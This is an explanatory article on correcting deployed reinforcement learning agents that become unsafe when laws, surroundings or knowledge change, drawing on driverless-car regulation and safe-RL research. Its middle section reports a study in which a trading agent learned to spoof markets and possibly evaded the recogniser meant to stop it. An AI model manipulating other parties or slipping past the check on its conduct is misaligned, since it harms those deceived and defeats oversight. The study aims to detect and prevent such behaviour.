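# Correcting reinforcement learning agents that become unsafe after deployment

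## How an unchanged policy becomes unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and backgammon, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. In each case, they trained the agent, then switched learning off before deploying it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". They say it suited these cases because the surroundings stayed the same or were easy to simulate, or because the deployment was brief or local.

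The longer an agent is deployed, the more time there is for something to go out of date. A legislature may pass a traffic law, a kind of vehicle may appear that no simulator contained, or an engineer may notice a dangerous habit that the agent had from the start. In each case, the agent's behaviour is unacceptable even though its parameters have not changed. A correction is any change that engineers then make to stop the behaviour. Which correction makes sense depends on what went out of date, and specifying that precisely requires some notation.

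### The decision process

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s. For a self-driving car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the road layout and the colour of the traffic light. The agent takes an action a, such as braking. The world then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the state includes as well as on the world, and the agent cannot take into account anything the state leaves out.

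A policy, written π(a|s), is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Because outcomes are partly random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows its policy. An agent with good action values can act greedily by choosing the available action with the largest Q.

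In a small problem, a table could hold every Q-value. A road has far too many states for that, so engineers train a neural network to compute the values or the policy. The network uses the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) for every state. Sharing parameters makes the method work on large problems, but it is also the main reason corrections are hard.

### Costs, limits and unsafe sets

Safety could be added to the reward as a large negative number for each collision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives several reasons why this falls short: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and there may be no smooth penalty that represents it. Because the reward is a single sum, saving enough minutes can also outweigh the penalty for scraping a cyclist.

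The usual answer is to keep a second account. In a constrained Markov decision process each action carries a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, and the cost counts violations of a safety requirement. With C for the total cost of a run, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal in its standard form:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Here E is the expectation and κ (kappa) is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, so that speeding and lane departures are limited separately.

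The E in front of the C means that the constraint limits the expected cost, so individual violations are still possible. If each unlawful pass of a bus has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.01, a policy that passes one bus unlawfully in every hundred trips meets the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a plant with a maximum temperature, where the guarantee is only statistical and does not rule out any single overheating. In theory, a limit of zero would rule out violations, because costs are never negative. But the agent can only estimate its expected cost, and a few thousand test runs are too few to distinguish zero from one in a million. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes the stricter options. Hard constraints apply at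 every time step, chance constraints cap the probability of a violation, and risk-sensitive criteria are based on the worst outcomes instead of the average.

A hard constraint needs an explicit definition of what it forbids, called the unsafe set. This can be a set of states (the car overlaps with a pedestrian) or of state-action pairs (passing when a bus has stopped). Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, connect the two by labelling a pair unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. A policy is then safe if its greedy action is never labelled unsafe in any state. This definition suits the small grid worlds of their experiments, but on a real road it would label nearly every action unsafe. Looking one step ahead is also not enough, because a car that is already going too fast to stop may still have permitted actions now and none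 a second later.

In all of these versions, whether a policy is safe depends on the requirements and the surroundings as well as the policy itself, so an unchanged policy can become unsafe.

### What can go out of date

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the constrained process in which the transitions, rewards, costs and limits can each differ from one period to the next, which provides a convenient checklist of possible changes.

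A rule change occurs when the costs, the limits or the unsafe set change but the transitions do not. For example, a car may brake as well as it did yesterday, but a manoeuvre that was legal then is now illegal. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal formal statement of the problem. A system is safe with respect to an unsafe set, someone adds a new region to that set after deployment, and the task is to keep the system out of the enlarged set while preserving as much of the original policy as possible.

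The surroundings have changed if the transitions change or if the agent reaches states that training never visited. Examples include worn brakes and a kind of object that was absent from training. Whether something counts as a change in the surroundings or in the rules depends partly on how the engineer models the situation. Lv and colleagues consider physical obstacles, but they treat an obstacle as a region to avoid and leave the equations of motion unchanged, which makes it formally a new rule. That treatment would not fit an obstacle that moves or reacts.

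People may also discover that the behaviour was unsafe all along, even though nothing in the process has changed. The cost function may have missed a requirement, or testing may never have reached the bad state. Coursey and colleagues' checklist does not include such discoveries because they change what people know rather than the process itself.

Behdin and colleagues use a different division, with four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own effect on its surroundings, outside changes in how the world works, evolving goals, and novelty. Evolving goals cover rule changes, and the other three are changes in the surroundings. They list regulation under both outside changes and evolving goals, which is probably right because a new traffic law changes both what the agent may do and how everyone else drives. They have no separate category for late discovery. Their closest concept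 is the "black swan", a rare and very bad event that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible, but many late discoveries concern ordinary situations.

What engineers can reuse depends on which of these happened. After a pure rule change, old driving recordings still describe the physics correctly, and engineers can reuse them once they have relabelled the costs. After a change in the surroundings, the recordings are partly out of date, and the old safety labels also need checking against current dynamics and sensing, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends. After a late discovery, the recordings may be fine, but the tests that approved the policy are suspect because they may well have missed other faults too.

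Behdin and colleagues support the popular remedy of letting deployed agents keep learning from reward wherever it is available. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy fails while an agent that keeps learning adapts. This is persuasive for rust, but the same agent would not learn to obey a new law, because the forbidden manoeuvre still earns as much reward as before. They note that human designers or stakeholders often impose such changes of goal, so someone has to write the new cost before the agent can learn from it.

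### Cases that strain the distinction

A police officer waves traffic through a red light, and a self-driving car stays where it is. The officer's gesture doesn't change the law. California's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires drivers to obey the signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". If that exception was already law when engineers trained the car, a cost function that penalised every crossing on red was wrong from the start, and the error was merely discovered late. The problem is worse if the state records the colour of the light but no gestures, because the policy then has to treat a red light the same way whether or not an officer is present. Changing the penalty can't fix that, so the agent needs a new input. The problem also arises in practice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in November 2026 partly over manual traffic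 control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A company may also move its fleet to a city with different traffic laws. The move changes the costs that apply to the cars, as well as the street layouts and local driving habits. Unlike when a new law replaces an old one, the old rules still apply in the original city, which affects how the policy should be corrected. Coursey and colleagues' definition accounts for this by requiring the policy to respect the cost limits of every earlier task as well as the current one. That requirement is right for a fleet that may return, but wrong after a repeal, because the policy would keep obeying a rule that no longer exists. If the two cities' rules contradict each other, such as when one requires driving on the left and the other on the right, no policy can satisfy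 both unless the state includes the city.

The last case is a rule that lawmakers relax, such as when they start allowing cars to pass stopped buses. The unsafe set shrinks, and a policy that stayed out of the larger set stays out of the smaller one. The same holds for costs: if c falls or κ rises, a policy with E[C] ≤ κ still satisfies the inequality. The agent remains safe but is over-cautious and forgoes reward it could now earn. Tomashevskiy writes that fixed constraints may become "either unsafe or overly conservative", and this is the second outcome. Correcting the policy would only improve its performance, so the correction can wait for the next regular update. However, if a speed limit rises from 80 to 110 km/h, a car that keeps to 80 breaks no law but has much faster traffic coming up behind it. That danger comes from the other drivers, so it counts as a change in the surroundings.

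### The bus and the truck

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped bus. Its network computes an action value of 10 for passing and 8 for waiting, so the greedy agent passes. A new rule then forbids passing. The rule doesn't change either value, because both represent expected reward, so the car keeps passing buses.

If each forbidden pass has a cost of 1 and we subtract a penalty of λ per unit of cost, passing is worth 10 − λ. The agent's choice changes once this value falls below 8, which happens when λ exceeds 2. A penalty of 1.9 doesn't change the choice in this state.

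Lagrangian methods, which *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) describes for lane-changing, adapt the multiplier λ during training. In the simplest scheme, λ rises while the measured cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is zero, and each violation adds 0.5. Even if the network's values adjust immediately to each change in λ, the car breaks the rule four or five times before it holds back, depending on whether it breaks the rule when the two choices tie at λ = 2. Such early violations are tolerable in a simulator. The same paper warns that Lagrangian methods can lower long-term cost without preventing individual hazardous actions early on.

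Unlike the arithmetic so far, a network has no entry for the 10 that an engineer can overwrite. Suppose the network computes the value of passing partly from one internal feature that responds to any large stopped vehicle. It would naturally learn such a feature because the best action under the old rule was the same behind a bus and behind a delivery truck, so earning the reward did not require telling them apart. A correction that lowers the feature's contribution by 3 brings the value of passing the bus down to 7, well below the threshold, and does the same for the truck.

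| Situation | Passing | Holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus or truck, before the correction | 10 | 8 | pass |
| Bus, shared feature lowered by 3 | 7 | 8 | hold back, as the new rule demands |
| Truck, shared feature lowered by 3 | 7 | 8 | hold back, for no reason |
| Bus, separate bus feature lowered by 3 | 7 | 8 | hold back, as the new rule demands |
| Truck, separate bus feature lowered by 3 | 10 | 8 | pass |

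Selectivity is the degree to which a correction changes the unsafe behaviour and nothing else. The version with the shared feature is not very selective, but the obvious safety scores would not detect this. Suppose a test has 10 buses and 90 parked trucks. The repair rate, the share of previously unsafe cases that are now safe, is 100%. The retention rate, the share of previously safe cases that are still safe, is also 100%, because waiting behind a parked truck is normally safe. Yet the car cannot get down a shopping street. Detecting this problem requires measuring the lost reward or the changed actions as well.

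Measurements on real networks show the same effect as the toy network with one shared feature, which by itself proves little about large networks. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn action values for Atari video games. In a typical run, a single gradient update, which adjusts the parameters slightly, changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states, although it used a batch of only 32 recorded transitions. When they asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. The effect shrank dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. It also shrank when they used a learning method that widens the gap in value between the best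 action and the runner-up, which makes sense because a small change in values can reverse the ranking when the gap is small. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes the same kind of unexpected change in states outside the training batch, and traces how changes in values and changes in policy cause further changes in each other.

These agents were still learning to play games, and many of the flips evidently did no harm to the score. A careful correction with smaller steps could disturb much less. But a small edit to a network may still have a large effect on behaviour. In a simulated aircraft-landing task, *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) recorded three times as many collisions after the agent had unlearned part of its training. Outside simulators, a Waymo update to how its cars predict other road users led an older courtesy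 feature to send the cars past stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator.

### Retraining as the benchmark

The obvious alternative to modifying a trained network is to add the new rule to the cost function, update the simulator, and train a new policy from scratch. The new policy inherits no behavior from the old one, so researchers tend to compare other corrections with it.

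Unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data. *UBA-ORL* (2026) calls it exact if the resulting model has the same distribution as one retrained without that data. For a rule change, the right comparison is instead with a policy retrained on all the data under the new costs. Recordings of cars passing a bus, with the new cost attached, give an agent a reason to avoid passing. Without those recordings, it has no particular reason to avoid it.

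Retraining is a less natural standard for selectivity, because a fresh run starts from different random parameters and may change behaviour that nobody had complained about. Behdin and colleagues, who favour continual learning, report the opposing argument that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its performance bounds before deployment. Retraining invalidates that catalogue, and the need to test again is one of the main reasons to avoid it.

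Retraining is sometimes impossible because the company that deploys an agent may not have the data or the simulator used to train it. Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, design their method for this situation. It removes the influence of maliciously altered training data without retraining from scratch or access to the original environment. A common compromise is to fine-tune the existing policy by training it further on the new objective. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. *Who Improves the Robot?* points out that a policy can lose its safety while keeping its task performance, so task scores may not reveal the damage.

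Lv and colleagues introduced five new obstacles into four simulated control problems and compared retraining from scratch with a repair confined to the region around each obstacle. The local repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times faster. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

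Retraining in this comparison had to produce both a policy and a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence proves that the system never enters the unsafe set. This is much harder than training a policy that only behaves well in tests, so the failures do not show that ordinary retraining would fail too. The original policy could drive straight through the place where the obstacle now stands, but any safe policy might have to go around it, so some of the 16.2% loss in reward may come from the detour.

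## New rules: traffic law and financial regulation

Lv and colleagues could describe each new obstacle to their repair method as a region of space. A new law is written in prose, so someone has to translate it into a form that a program can check before engineers can retrain or repair an agent or block its actions. California rewrote its rules for driverless cars in 2026, and most of the new rules are fairly easy to translate, but rules against market manipulation are much harder.

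### What California changed in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced the new regulations on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations partly carry out Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began on 1 July 2026 for any company that operates driverless cars under a California permit, including companies whose cars were already on the road.

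Only some of the duties affect how a car drives. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a company must answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and an official standing next to a car must be able to reach a remote operator just as fast through a voice link. These two duties require staff and hardware but no retraining. The remote operator must also be able to immobilise the car or move it as the official directs, so outside commands must be able to override the policy. Emergency geofencing changes driving most directly. A police officer, dispatcher or other emergency official can send the company a message that identifies an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The message includes an initial duration, which the official can extend.

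Since July, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. This makes violations more likely to become known, though it doesn't forbid anything new. The trucking magazine Land Line reported critics' objection that the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. The regulations partly address this by letting the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, road types or hours without suspending the whole permit.

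Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California freeways in November because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. This rule change is simple to formalise. The freeways themselves have not changed, but every freeway state is now in the unsafe set, and a route planner can comply by avoiding freeways. Avoiding freeways does not help the cars recognise a closed lane, which was the original problem.

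The regulations also set a deadline for corrections. To get a permit, a company must certify that it will provide software updates by the date any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. If someone else owns the car, the company must keep its driving system off public roads until the car has the update. Engineers therefore have only the time between a law's passage and its effective date to prepare the update. For the 2024 law that was well over a year, but the final regulations came only two months before its July effective date. Expanding what the cars may do takes longer, because a company that wants to add road types or areas, or to remove a restriction it has declared, must submit an amended application and, for an ordinary car, drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

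### One rule written four ways

The geofencing order specifies a location and a duration, so the simplest way to formalise it is as an unsafe set. Engineers add the active areas and their expiry times to the state, then forbid every state in which the car is inside an active area. This works for cars outside the area, but a car already inside when the order arrives is immediately in the unsafe set, whatever it does. Engineers can avoid this by instead forbidding state-action pairs that take a car from outside an active area to inside it, but that rule doesn't require cars already inside to leave.

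A cost function can make driverless cars leave a prohibited area by penalizing each minute they spend inside. But if each entry adds 1 to the cost and each minute adds 0.1, staying for ten minutes is as bad as one unlawful entry, a trade-off that isn't in the statute. Copying the legal penalty doesn't help much either. A later California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). If the cost function copied this fine, an agent could block a fire engine for 29 minutes without penalty. Human drivers usually have other reasons to move out of the way, but the agent has only its reward and cost to guide it.

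Temporal logic is a notation for requirements that extend over time. G means "always", X means "at the next step", and F≤t means "at some point within time t". The order then becomes three formulas:

G(message → F≤2 min direction)

G(active ∧ outside → X(outside ∨ ¬active))

G(direction ∧ inside → F≤T(outside ∨ ¬active))

The first formula expresses the company's duty to pass on the message. The second keeps cars outside an active area from entering it, and the third gives cars inside a time T to get out. The statute sets no value for T, and its two-minute limit applies only to the company's direction to the fleet. The California DMV wrote in its April announcement that companies must direct their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of a message, which could be read as a deadline for either the direction or the departure. If an engineer sets T to two minutes, a car boxed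 in by fire engines will violate the third formula. Similarly, a car travelling at 50 km/h two metres from the boundary will violate the second whatever it does.

Some exceptions are easy to encode because they depend on fixed facts about the vehicle. The statute applies only to vehicles with no human operator on board, and heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link but not from geofencing. The DMV's regulations contain a harder exception. They require cars to be designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users. This presumably covers geofencing too, since that rule is part of the Vehicle Code. The exception can be written in a formula as "∨ necessary", but no sensor measures necessity, so a program would have to estimate what would have happened if the car had obeyed.

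For a condition like this, engineers can train a recogniser, a classifier that learns from labelled recordings and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a stretch of behaviour resembles a violation. Notices of noncompliance can supply labels, but not very good ones. They cover only what an officer happened to see, so the lack of a notice is weak evidence that the car complied. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest whether the violation took place. The message already contains the boundary of the area, so there is no reason to learn it from examples. A sensible design would probably take the area from the message, use formulas for the timing, and keep the recogniser for the safety exception.

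### Rules supplied as an input

Developers can't train a car separately for each emergency, because nobody knows where the next fire will be. The policy therefore has to take the restricted area as an input, for instance as a map layer that marks the forbidden streets. During training, the simulator picks areas at random and penalizes the agent for entering them, so the policy learns to avoid whatever streets are marked. When a real order arrives, the map layer can then be updated without changing the policy's parameters.

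The same method would have helped the car that kept passing stopped buses, if its network had been trained with an extra input set to 1 where the law forbids passing a bus and 0 elsewhere. Operators could then set the input to 1 when the new rule took effect and back to 0 if it were repealed. The car's behavior behind delivery trucks would not change, as long as the network had learned to ignore the input there. A fleet that works in two cities with contradictory rules could use a different setting in each.

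However, someone has to foresee the kind of rule before training. If a policy has a switch only for buses, adding one for ambulances after deployment means changing the network and training it again. A policy may also do badly with settings far from those it trained on. If the simulator never closed more than a few blocks, the policy might fail when officials close half the city.

The alternative is to keep the rule outside the policy. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, combined learned policies with algorithms that determine at each step which actions comply with a formal specification. The specifications ranged from collision avoidance to traffic rules for ships, written in temporal logic. Agents trained this way typically learned at least as fast as agents that were informed about safety through the reward.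 Krasowski contrasts this approach with verifying the whole policy in advance, which for a car would mean covering every possible traffic situation and starting again after each update.

Because the specification is separate, engineers could in principle replace it without retraining the policy, as with shields. But the policy's preferences would still reflect the old rule. It might choose a street full of bus stops based on being able to pass the buses, then lose time obeying the new rule by waiting behind each one. A policy that takes the rule as an input can account for it when planning.

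All of this requires a precise specification. Krasowski calls writing one tedious even for collision avoidance, because a definition that isn't tight enough leaves only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection.

### Cause and intent

Traffic rules about speed or location suit safe reinforcement learning because they forbid particular states, but many other laws do not. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by the information a program would need to check whether an agent had broken them. The position paper has no experiments, and Ashton cautions that it was written by a computer scientist rather than a practising lawyer.

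An agent's current state is enough to tell whether it is breaking a speed limit. Other laws forbid causing a state rather than the state itself. For example, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions. Penalizing an agent whenever the market is disorderly would sometimes punish it for disorder it didn't cause. Assigning the penalty correctly requires a causal model that can estimate what the market would have done without the agent. Physical safety constraints rarely need this distinction, since a drone that must stay away from a volcano violates the constraint whether it flew there or the wind blew it there.

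Careless driving is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, so the program has to evaluate a sequence of actions. Attempted murder and possession of drugs with intent to supply are offences because of a harm that has not happened yet. For these offences, the program has to predict what the agent would have gone on to do, which probably requires access to its policy.

Laws differ from ordinary constraints most in their use of intent. A cost function depends on what happened, while criminal law often depends on what the person meant to happen. Murder requires that the accused either wanted the death or caused it as a side effect of pursuing something else. Recklessness and negligence are lower levels of fault that depend on how foreseeable the harm was. Ashton proposes that an artificial agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it.

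Half of this definition is easier to apply to a reinforcement learning agent than to a person, because the agent's value function is a written record of which states it favours. Foreseeability is harder to apply, because a model-free agent stores how good each action is but doesn't predict what the action will lead to, so strictly speaking it foresees nothing. An objective test avoids this problem by using the judgement of an outside observer. Ashton points out that such a test also prevents an agent from justifying an illegal policy with a conveniently wrong model of the world.

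For a law about intent, the cost c(s,a) becomes something like c(h,a,π), where h is the history so far and π is the policy. Two traders could then submit identical orders at the same time, and only one of them would have broken the law.

### An agent that discovers spoofing

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, a trader spoofs by placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Placing and cancelling orders are otherwise lawful. A typical spoofer owns some shares and posts large bids just below the best current price. Other traders mistake the bids for real demand and raise their own. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the bids. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trading agent would discover spoofing without encouragement, and whether a learned recogniser could prevent it.

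The experiments used a simulated stock market with 1,010 background traders. Of these, 500 submitted partly random orders around a private valuation, and 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their own estimate of the stock's value. The other ten were high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price movements from the balance of orders on the market. These ten were especially vulnerable to spoofing because they responded to bids that nobody had accepted yet.

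Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand, ran it in this market, and cut every trader's record into sequences of twenty actions. This gave 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2% came from the spoofer. The recogniser was a neural network that learned to identify the spoofer's sequences. It used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. On about half a million sequences held back for testing, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

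This accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to a real market. The label meant "produced by the hand-written spoofer", so the network only had to tell one program apart from traders built to behave quite differently. A similar network that saw only the pattern of orders and cancellations did almost as well, with 556 false alarms and 18 misses, but honest traders in real markets also cancel orders all the time. Byrd also cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by disguising its activity as market making, the ordinary business of quoting prices to both buyers and sellers.

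Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with a Q-learning agent, which learns a table of action values. Its state was a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, had open orders, or would meet its profit target by selling now. It could buy at the market price, bid slightly below it, refresh a bid, cancel, sell or do nothing. The reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. Each agent trained for ten simulated market days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times for each variant.

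An agent that could only buy, sell or do nothing made an average of $405 a day, and the recogniser's output was almost zero. With the full set of actions, the agent averaged between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its bids, and made most of the money from the high-frequency traders. The recogniser's output averaged 0.755, close to the 0.842 for a fixed spoofing strategy. The agent learned to spoof because it was profitable, although nothing in the reward referred to spoofing.

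In the last experiment, Byrd trained new agents using the recogniser's output, Θ, as a guide. One method, reward shaping, multiplies the reward for a profitable trade by 1 − Θ, so a profit of $1,000 counts as $100 if Θ is 0.9. The other, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses actions but not the reward. The agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. Action reranking runs the recogniser on the recent history with each candidate action added, then replaces Q with Q × (1 − Θ). For example, if a bid has a value of 3 and doing nothing has a value of 2, the agent normally bids 73% of the time. If Θ is 0.9 for the bid and 0 for doing nothing, the bid's value falls to 0.3 and its probability to 15%.

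| Strategy | Recogniser output | Own daily profit ($) | High-frequency traders ($) | Fastest of these ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Fixed, spoofing | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Learned, unable to cancel | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Learned, unconstrained | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learned, with reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
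| Learned, with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof. They made about forty times as much as the honest agents and roughly a third as much as the unconstrained one. They also avoided its rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted its fake bids. The unconstrained agent in this comparison placed bids for 2,500 shares, but it made the most money with bids for 1,500. The reranked agent made only 18% as much as that best run, though the two may not be directly comparable if the guided agents also used the larger size.

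The other traders' losses cast some doubt on the conclusion. The high-frequency traders lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest strategy. The fastest of them lost $12,070 to the reranked agent, not far from the $14,827 it lost to the deliberate spoofer. Some of the guided agents' profit may be legitimate, because they could place patient bids that the restricted agent could not. But the losses fell on the traders that fake bids deceive, so the agents may have found a form of manipulation that the recogniser had not learned. Byrd defines spoofing in these experiments as a high recogniser output, so that output can't show whether the agents were manipulating the market in some other way. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only what the recogniser detects, and recommends using several detectors together.

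Byrd guided new agents from the start of training and did not correct one that had already learned to spoof. Correcting such an agent with reward shaping would require further training. Reranking acts when the agent chooses an action, so engineers could in principle add it to a trained agent and replace the recogniser when the law changes. They would first have to change the formula, because multiplying an action's value by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the recogniser's score, lowers the value only if it is positive. If the recogniser gives a score of 0.9 to an action worth −2, the action's value rises to −0.2 and the agent becomes more likely to choose it. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid this.

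### When a rule change is more than a new cost

Adding a new cost function and leaving everything else unchanged is an accurate way to represent the freeway ban, but it fails in several ways for a law against spoofing.

In Byrd's example, a trader buys shares, places three bids, sells the shares and cancels the bids, which looks like spoofing. The same eight actions look innocent in a different order: bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel. If every type of action has a fixed cost, both sequences have the same total, so no limit on the total can forbid one and allow the other. To distinguish them, the cost of an action has to depend on the actions before it.

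Engineers can often fix this by adding memory to the state. If the state records whether the agent has open bids, a penalty for selling while bids are open applies to the first sequence but not the second. Byrd's two hand-written strategies differ in just this respect, since the honest one never sells with orders open. In real markets, though, this rule would also penalize traders who have honest reasons to bid and sell at the same time, and an agent could evade it by canceling its bids a moment before selling.

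Ashton points out that a law against a sequence of actions can become a law against a state if the state includes a variable that records the sequence. Many such laws would greatly increase the number of possible states, since twenty yes-or-no variables multiply it by about a million. A neural network doesn't need to list every state, but a deployed policy was trained without the new variables. Engineers therefore have to change its inputs as well as its cost function, and train it on situations in which the new inputs matter.

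The ban's intent requirement creates a different problem. Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that enforces the spoofing ban, excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. If so, the agent could legally place orders that would be illegal for a human. This defence would presumably weaken if the developer had seen the recogniser's output and deployed the agent anyway.

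Engineers can put an agent with a frozen policy in a simulated market where its bid is about to be accepted and see whether it cancels, a test that would be hard to run on a human. A trader who wants the shares lets the purchase go through, while a spoofer cancels. The result depends on what the agent would do in circumstances that may never have occurred, so the cost of a real bid can't be calculated from the trading record alone. Repeated tests could supply labels for a recogniser, but engineers would have to rerun them after each correction, because the correction changes the policy being tested.

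Sometimes nobody yet knows what cost to assign to an agent's action. Financial penalties can come years after the trades, as Byrd notes, and they may depend on an interpretation that did not exist when the agent was trained. The geofencing rule had a milder version of this problem. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies and other commenters objected that the draft definition of an "avoidance area" went further than the statute, and the DMV changed it. An engineer who had already built the draft definition into a cost function would have had to revise the function before the rule took effect.

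If one interpretation forbids everything the other does and more, engineers can correct the agent to follow the stricter one, and it will comply with both. This can be expensive. Byrd's restricted agent could not cancel an order, so it could not spoof under any interpretation, but it made $405 a day, while the reranked agent made $21,871. Sometimes there is no stricter version. If one official orders all cars out of an area and another tells a car there to stay where it is, the car can't obey both. Ashton suggests that agents may need a ranking of laws for such conflicts, but that ranking is also open to interpretation. Until a court or regulator decides, engineers can keep the raw recordings along with the labels, because a later ruling may change which recordings count as violations.

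## New objects: things the agent never saw in training

Companies can read a new law before it takes effect, but a new kind of object may appear without warning. A car might come across its first delivery robot, or a mattress that fell off a van, when no simulator contained either. The car's response depends on its perception system, which turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, and on its policy, which chooses an action based on that description. A failure in either one can make the car hit the mattress, so the two can look identical from the outside even though they need different corrections.

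### From the sensor to the action

The decision process described earlier gives the policy the state of the world, s. In practice, a policy receives only an observation, o, which sensors and perception software produce from s. For a car, o might be a list of nearby objects with a class, position and speed for each. If the perception system never learned to recognise mattresses, it may omit one from the list, label it as something familiar such as a plastic bag, or label it as an unknown object.

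If the mattress is missing from the list, the policy has to respond as it would on an empty road. Suppose that driving on is worth 10 on an empty road and −990 if there is a mattress, while slowing down is worth 8 in both cases. If a fraction p of the roads that look empty contain a mattress, driving on is worth 10 − 1000p on average. The best policy drives on and hits every unseen mattress when p is below 1 in 500, and slows down on every road that looks empty when p is above that. Retraining can switch the policy between these two behaviors, but it can't make the car slow down only for mattresses. To do that, engineers have to train the perception system on mattresses or add a sensor that detects them. Methods that repair the policy around a new obstacle, such as the certificate repair by Lv and colleagues, also need the obstacle's position.

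If the perception system labels the mattress a plastic bag, the policy may drive over it, as it should with a real bag. Engineers could retrain the policy to avoid everything with that label, but the car would then brake for real bags too, just as the corrected car in the earlier example waited behind parked trucks. Retraining works better if the list also includes each object's height, because the policy can learn to avoid tall "bags". Otherwise the perception system has to learn the new class. Engineers can't rely on low confidence to reveal the wrong label. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) cites earlier research in which neural classifiers assigned high confidence to anomalous inputs.

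If the perception system labels an object "unknown" and reports its location correctly, the policy probably caused any collision that follows. A policy that never received the label "unknown" in training still outputs some action, but nobody has checked whether that action is sensible. A reasonable correction is to retrain the policy in a simulator with random shapes labelled "unknown" scattered around, penalizing collisions with them. Engineers can instead add a rule outside the policy that forbids driving into unknown objects.

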